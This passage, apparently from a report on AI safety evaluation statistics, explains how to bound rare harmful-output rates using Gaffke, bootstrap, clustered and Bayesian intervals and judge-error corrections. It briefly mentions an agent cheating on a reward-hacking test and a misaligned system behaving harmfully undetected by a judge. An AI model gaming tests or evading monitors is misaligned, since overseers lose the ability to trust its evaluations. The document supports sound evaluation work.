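Among these methods, an interval based on a test that Gaffke proposed in 2005 was the narrowest in recent comparisons. For an upper bound, the tester adds one invented output with the highest possible score, gives every output a random weight from an exponential distribution, and computes the weighted average. The bound is the 95 percent quantile of that average over many sets of weights. When all scores are zero or one, it equals the Clopper-Pearson bound. The method resembles Anglin's bootstrap with an added failure, but has a guarantee for independent data. Vlassis and Thomas proved this guarantee, previously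 a conjecture, in 2026, according to Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*.

The next table compares one-sided 95 percent bounds on the average severity for 10,000 outputs, in units of 1 in 10,000. The figures are original calculations.

| Method | No failures | Four failures scoring 0.25 | Four failures scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
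| Wald | 0 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| Studentised bootstrap | 0 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Gaffke | 3.0 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.6 | 11 | 18 |
| Hoeffding | 122 | 123 | 126 |

In the middle column, the bootstrap bound is lower than Gaffke's because it is calculated as if no failure could be worse than the ones already seen. Gaffke's bound allows for failures with a score of 1 that the evaluation missed. This makes it only 1.6 in 10,000 higher than the bootstrap bound, and still less than half of the 9.2 in 10,000 that a tester would get by counting each mild failure as a full one.

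*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared two-sided 95 percent intervals for samples of 5, 10 and 30 observations, each scored 0, ½ or 1, and calculated their exact coverage for 3,321 score distributions. With 30 observations, Gaffke's interval had an average width of 0.27, compared with 0.32 for betting, 0.47 for Hoeffding and 0.85 for empirical Bernstein. The Wald interval was narrower, at 0.24, but its coverage fell to 31 percent for the least favourable distribution.

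Owen described guaranteed intervals for bounded data as much wider than normal intervals, which is true of the older methods. Ming and colleagues prove that for a fixed distribution and a large sample, Gaffke's interval becomes as narrow as the normal interval. They also show that a slight improvement on Gaffke's interval is possible. The main weakness of Gaffke's interval is that its guarantee requires independent outputs. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) notes that the guarantee can fail when outputs depend on earlier ones, even if each output has the same expected score given the past. Betting methods remain valid in that case.

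Importance weights have no natural limit, but a tester can impose one by drawing some whole answers from the original model. If a share a of the draws comes from the original, the combined probability of any answer is at least a × P(x), so no weight can exceed 1/a. (Angell and colleagues blend the two models token by token, which is much weaker protection. In an equal blend, the weight of a 100-token answer can be as high as 2^100.)

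Guaranteeing the bound then loses more precision than importance sampling gains. If half of the 500 draws come from the original model, the largest possible weight is 2. A valid bound has to allow for answers of that weight in about 3 of every 500 draws, since the evaluation could have missed them. Gaffke's bound for the example with 40 failures would be about 120 in 10,000, while 500 outputs drawn directly from the original model with no failures would give a bound of 60 in 10,000. To benefit from importance sampling, a tester therefore has to assume that the altered model does not suppress any important kind of failure, and they cannot test that assumption with an interval computed from the weights.

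## What changes when prompts are sampled repeatedly or the judge makes mistakes?

Sampling another answer to a prompt takes far less work than writing a new prompt, so many evaluations collect several answers per prompt. But answers to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so a hundred of them provide little information about other prompts.

### The rate on these prompts or on all prompts

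Each prompt has a failure rate, the probability that a random answer to it is harmful. A tester may want to bound the average failure rate over the fixed set of prompts in the test, or over the population those prompts came from, such as everything users ask.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts 100 times each with no failures. For the fixed set, the rule of three applies to all 100,000 answers and gives a bound of 3 in 100,000. This bound holds even if some prompts are riskier than others, because for a given average rate, seeing no failures is most likely when all prompts have the same rate. For the population, the bound is about 3 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. If 3 in 1,000 prompts always produced a harmful answer, a random set of 1,000 would contain none of them 5 percent of the time, and collecting more answers per prompt would not reveal the risk.

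Gray Swan's reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. If an agent never cheated in any of them, and the scenarios were a random sample of workplace tasks, the upper bound on its cheating rate across such tasks would still be 11 percent, however many times each scenario was run.

Anglin argues that the choice depends only on whether the system will be used on texts beyond those from which the sample came. A developer who compares two versions of a model on a standard benchmark may need only the fixed-set rate. A claim about deployment requires the population rate and prompts that resemble a random sample of real use.

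### How much prompts differ

The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much prompts can differ. Its 313 harmful requests come from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and contain no jailbreaks. The table adds four models to the results for Llama 3.1 8B and gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Single most likely answer | At least once in 10,000 answers |
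|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it is not a failure rate. If all 313 requests had the same failure rate for Llama 3.1 8B, 74 percent would imply a rate of about 1.3 in 10,000. One random answer to each request would then produce 0.04 failures on average, but the model's most likely answers included about five. A most likely answer is not a random draw, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a few requests fail often and most fail rarely.

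Rewording a request slightly can also change its estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found that this happened often when they had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated rate of 1.3 in 10 million, but the worst of the 25 rewrites had a rate of 28 percent. A very low rate on one wording is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low when users word the same request differently.

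Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30 percent of the rewrites to predict the worst failure rate among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. They describe splitting all 7,725 rewrites at random, which would leave nearly every held-out request with several closely related requests in the evaluation set. The result therefore provides less evidence about requests on new subjects.

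### Standard errors and resamples from whole prompts

For the population rate, the independent units are prompts, not answers. Suppose there are G prompts with the same number of answers each, and let ȳ_g be the share of answers to prompt g that fail. The estimate p̂ is the average of these shares, and its cluster-robust standard error is

SE = √(Σ(ȳ_g − p̂)²) / G

When prompts have different numbers of answers, a more general formula gives the standard error, and Miller recommends it for language model evaluations. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, the formula takes the ordinary squared standard error and adds, for every pair of answers to the same prompt, the product of their deviations from the mean divided by the square of the total number of answers. If answers to a prompt tend to fail together, these products are positive on average and the standard error grows.

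Survey statisticians describe the growth with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For B answers per prompt it is about

1 + ρ(B − 1)

where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With 100 answers per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 100,000 answers are worth about 9,200 independent ones.

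The studentised cluster bootstrap draws G prompts with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, and uses the cluster-robust standard error throughout. When every prompt has the same number of answers, this is the ordinary studentised bootstrap applied to the G prompt averages.

The number of failing prompts, m, therefore replaces the number of failures, k. A resample contains no failing prompts with probability (1 − m/G)^G, or about e^(−m), so a finite 95 percent bound requires at least three failing prompts, however many harmful answers they produced.

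### Two hundred failures from two prompts

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts 100 times each and gives 200 harmful answers, which are all of its answers to two of the prompts. The estimated rate is 0.2 percent, the intra-class correlation is 1 and the design effect is 100, so the evaluation provides only as much information about the rate as two failures among 1,000 independent outputs.

The table gives one-sided 95 percent bounds for this evaluation. The last column shows how often each method's bound would be too low if 4 in 1,000 prompts in the population always failed and the rest never did. All figures are original calculations.

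| Method | Upper bound | Share of evaluations with a bound that is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson on 100,000 answers | 0.22% | 43% |
| Normal, cluster-robust | 0.43% | 9% |
| Studentised cluster bootstrap | 100% | 1.8% |
| The same, without empty resamples | 0.34% | 24% |
| Clopper-Pearson on 1,000 prompts | 0.63% | 1.8% |

The binomial bound of 0.22 percent is valid for the average rate on these 1,000 prompts, but it falls below the population rate in 43 percent of evaluations. The next three bounds are the same as for two failures among 1,000 independent outputs, so the Wald and bootstrap methods have their usual weaknesses with so few failures.

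The last row counts each prompt once, as failing if any of its 100 answers fails. A prompt's failure rate cannot exceed its probability of failing at least once in 100 answers, so an upper bound on the share of failing prompts is also an upper bound on the population failure rate. Gaffke's bound, applied to the 1,000 prompt averages, is also 0.63 percent here, and would be lower if the two failing prompts failed only some of the time.

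Clustering matters little if prompts have similar failure rates. If all 1,000 prompts had the same rate, 200 failures would typically be spread over about 180 of them. Every method except the prompt count would then give a bound of 0.22 to 0.23 percent. The prompt count would give a bound that is far too high.

A bootstrap bound may not be useful even when more than three prompts fail, because uneven failure counts cause the same instability as uneven importance weights. For example, if four prompts produce 100, 98, 1 and 1 harmful answers, the upper bound is 28 percent.

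### Which cluster methods have researchers tested?

Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. Each cluster had its own success rate, which varied around the model's overall rate. In small samples, ordinary normal, cluster-robust normal and bootstrap intervals all fell below their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

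That model had an advantage in the main experiment because the simulation generated data from the distributions the model assumed. It also did well when the overall success rates came from other distributions or were fixed at 50, 80 or 95 percent. However, a 95 percent success rate is still far from the 99.99 percent that matters for rare harmful outputs.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method for this kind of clustered data. Anglin later tested one from survey statistics. It divides the sample size by the design effect, adjusts the result for the small number of clusters, and uses this adjusted sample size in the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula.

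In Anglin's simulation, each cluster is a person who wrote several texts, and a classifier labels the texts with an average accuracy of 90 percent. Each sample contains 5 to 50 people, and the intra-class correlation is about 0.1. With about 30 texts per person, a 95 percent Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the clustering covered the true accuracy only about 65 percent of the time. With 20 people, the interval adjusted for clustering covered the true accuracy 94.7 percent of the time.

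The bootstrap results depended on the resampling method. A cluster bootstrap keeps all the texts of each person it draws. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each person, which adds variation. Anglin improved both by adding an invented person with one correct and one incorrect text. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the improved cluster bootstrap reached 91.7 percent coverage and the improved hierarchical bootstrap reached 94.7 percent. With only three texts per person, the cluster version's coverage was close to 95 percent, while the hierarchical version's intervals were wider than necessary.

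For the same total number of texts, sampling more people and taking fewer texts from each made the estimates more precise. With 400 texts, the margin of error was 4.3 percentage points at 10 texts per person and 9.3 points at 50. When Anglin instead drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population, intervals that ignored the clustering had about the right coverage. Similarly, a safety tester who can sample outputs at random from real traffic can use the exact binomial bound for the harmful-output rate in that traffic.

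*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate computer programs. It warns that resampling only individual runs "dramatically" understates uncertainty, because it leaves out differences between scenarios and configurations.

All three studies took quantiles of the resampled rates, so none of them tested a studentised version. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, made a fourth comparison, but its abstract does not specify the type of cluster bootstrap. It found that the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, and that estimates of the effect of a model's reasoning setting were four times less sensitive to it under a hierarchical Bayesian model. This stability does not establish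 good coverage, because the Bayesian model pulls extreme results towards an overall average, which makes its estimates steadier whether or not they are right.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the prompts' failure rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. In the version by Bowyer and colleagues, prompt t has a rate

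θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

where θ is the population rate and d controls how similar the prompts are. A large d makes all prompts nearly alike, while a d close to zero makes most of them either always fail or never fail. The prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the prior for d is an exponential distribution with mean 1.

For the two prompts that failed 100 times each, a very small d fits the data best. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent upper bound on θ is about 0.5 percent, which is between the cluster-robust normal bound and the exact bound on failing prompts. Unlike the studentised bootstrap, this model gives a finite bound with two failing prompts, but that bound depends on the priors and the beta shape.

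The published code needs changes for use with rare failures. It draws 10,000 values of θ from the uniform prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. On average, only one of those draws is below 1 in 10,000, so the bound for a very safe model would depend on a few draws.

Learning the common distribution from the data is important. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, instead give each prompt in a fixed set its own independent beta prior. From the results they compute the average rate, the worst prompt's rate, or the number of prompts above a threshold. This works well when prompts have moderate rates, but the estimates can be badly wrong when failures are rare. With a uniform prior on each of 1,000 prompts and no failures in 100 answers to each, every prompt has an estimated failure rate of 1/102. Because the thousand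 priors together outweigh the data, the average is about 1 percent, with a 95 percent upper bound of 1.03 percent, whereas the exact bound for the fixed set is 0.003 percent.

With few clusters, even a hierarchical model is uncertain about how much the clusters differ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in benchmark results comes from the agent software around a model. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench, the posterior distribution for this variance had a median of 0.19 but a mean of 0.27, because of a long right tail that a single best estimate misses. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists two practical drawbacks of hierarchical models: testers may find it hard to express their prior knowledge as a distribution, and the models can be harder to compute than a bootstrap.

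### A judge that is wrong once in a thousand

So far, a failure has meant any output that the judge marks as harmful. If the judge makes mistakes, the rate of marked outputs differs from the rate of outputs that really are harmful. Let p now be the true harmful rate. Let S be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The observed rate r is then

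r = S × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that S is 90 percent, f is 0.1 percent and p is 0.01 percent. Among 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 10.9 on average, and only about one in twelve of those flags is a real failure. For a model that never produces a harmful output, the judge would flag 10 on average. These counts typically vary by about three, so a tester cannot use them to tell the two models apart.

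Testing the judge on 1,000 harmless outputs is not enough to show that its false-positive rate, f, is below the harmful rate in this example. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would make no mistakes on them 37 percent of the time. Finding no false positives gives an upper bound on f of 0.3 percent, thirty times the harmful rate. To show that f is below 0.01 percent, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless outputs without a false positive.

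False positives make an upper bound on harm more cautious. Because r is at least S × p, the true rate p is at most r/S, so a tester can ignore f and divide an upper bound on r by a lower bound on S. Suppose the judge flags nothing in 10,000 outputs and catches all 30 harmful examples in a separate test. With 97.5 percent confidence for each bound, r is at most 3.7 in 10,000 and S is at least 88 percent. The bound on p is then 4.2 in 10,000 with at least 95 percent confidence, compared with 3 in 10,000 for a perfect judge.

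Harmful outputs that the judge misses are the greater danger, and they are harder to measure. The 30 examples have to resemble the failures of the model under test, but those failures are too rare for anyone to have a random sample of them. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully without being detected.

People can remove most false positives by checking every flagged output, which takes little work because only about eleven in 10,000 outputs are flagged. Checking unflagged outputs for missed harms is impractical because, at the rates above, only about 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful.

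### Intervals that correct for judge error

Solving the formula for p gives a corrected estimate, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

p̂ = (r̂ − f̂) / (Ŝ − f̂)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval around this estimate. It includes the uncertainty in r̂ from the test outputs and in f̂ and Ŝ from a human-labelled calibration set. In simulations with 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, the interval had close to 95 percent coverage at every true rate from 0 to 100 percent. But the simulated judge was wrong on 10 percent of one class and 30 percent of the other, so even at a true rate of zero it made a hundred or more errors per test, enough for the normal approximation to work well.

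When the judge is more accurate and failures are rare, the correction can raise the upper limit instead of lowering it. Suppose the judge flags 11 of 10,000 outputs, and in calibration it flagged none of 1,000 harmless outputs and 90 of 100 harmful ones. The upper end of Lee and colleagues' 95 percent interval is 0.27 percent. Treating all 11 flags as harmful and dividing the exact upper limit by 0.9 gives 0.22 percent. The corrected limit is higher because the uncertainty about f is several times larger than the uncertainty about r.

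Lee and colleagues also work out when a judge is worth using, given a fixed number of human labels. If the judge can label unlimited outputs for free and has the same error rate on harmful and harmless outputs, their condition implies that this error rate must be below about p, the harmful rate. When p is 1 in 10,000, a judge that errs more than once in 10,000 outputs gives a less precise corrected estimate than human labels on a random sample.

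*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a failure rate is below a threshold. The test uses the formula above to convert the threshold on the true failure rate into one on the observed rate, then lowers it to allow for sampling and calibration error. The paper's main example uses a threshold of 25 percent. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 judged outputs, a sensitivity of 90 percent and one false positive among 1,000 harmless calibration outputs, the lowered threshold is negative, so no model could pass. The paper acknowledges that its normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggests using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

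*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) resamples test outputs and calibration outputs separately, so that the bootstrap includes both sources of error. But if the calibration set contains no false positives, the estimate of f is exactly zero in every resample, and studentising does not help with this.

Fiedler's main concern is reusing one calibration for several models. On biology questions, one judge's S − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, using a shared calibration ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting S − f for each model as a check on the judge. This check is too weak for rare failures. The judge in the earlier example has an S − f of 0.899 out of a possible 1, yet eleven of its twelve flags are false. If a new model's writing style raised the judge's false-positive rate from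 0.10 to 0.12 percent, the increase would be twice the true harmful rate.

Judge errors can also cluster by prompt. If a judge misreads a harmless request, it may flag every answer to it. Sampling more answers would not expose the mistake, so if two prompts fail 100 times out of 100, a person should read the answers before anyone calculates a bound. As Kher and colleagues note, when the judge's verdicts vary at random, the estimated rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline and not the model alone.
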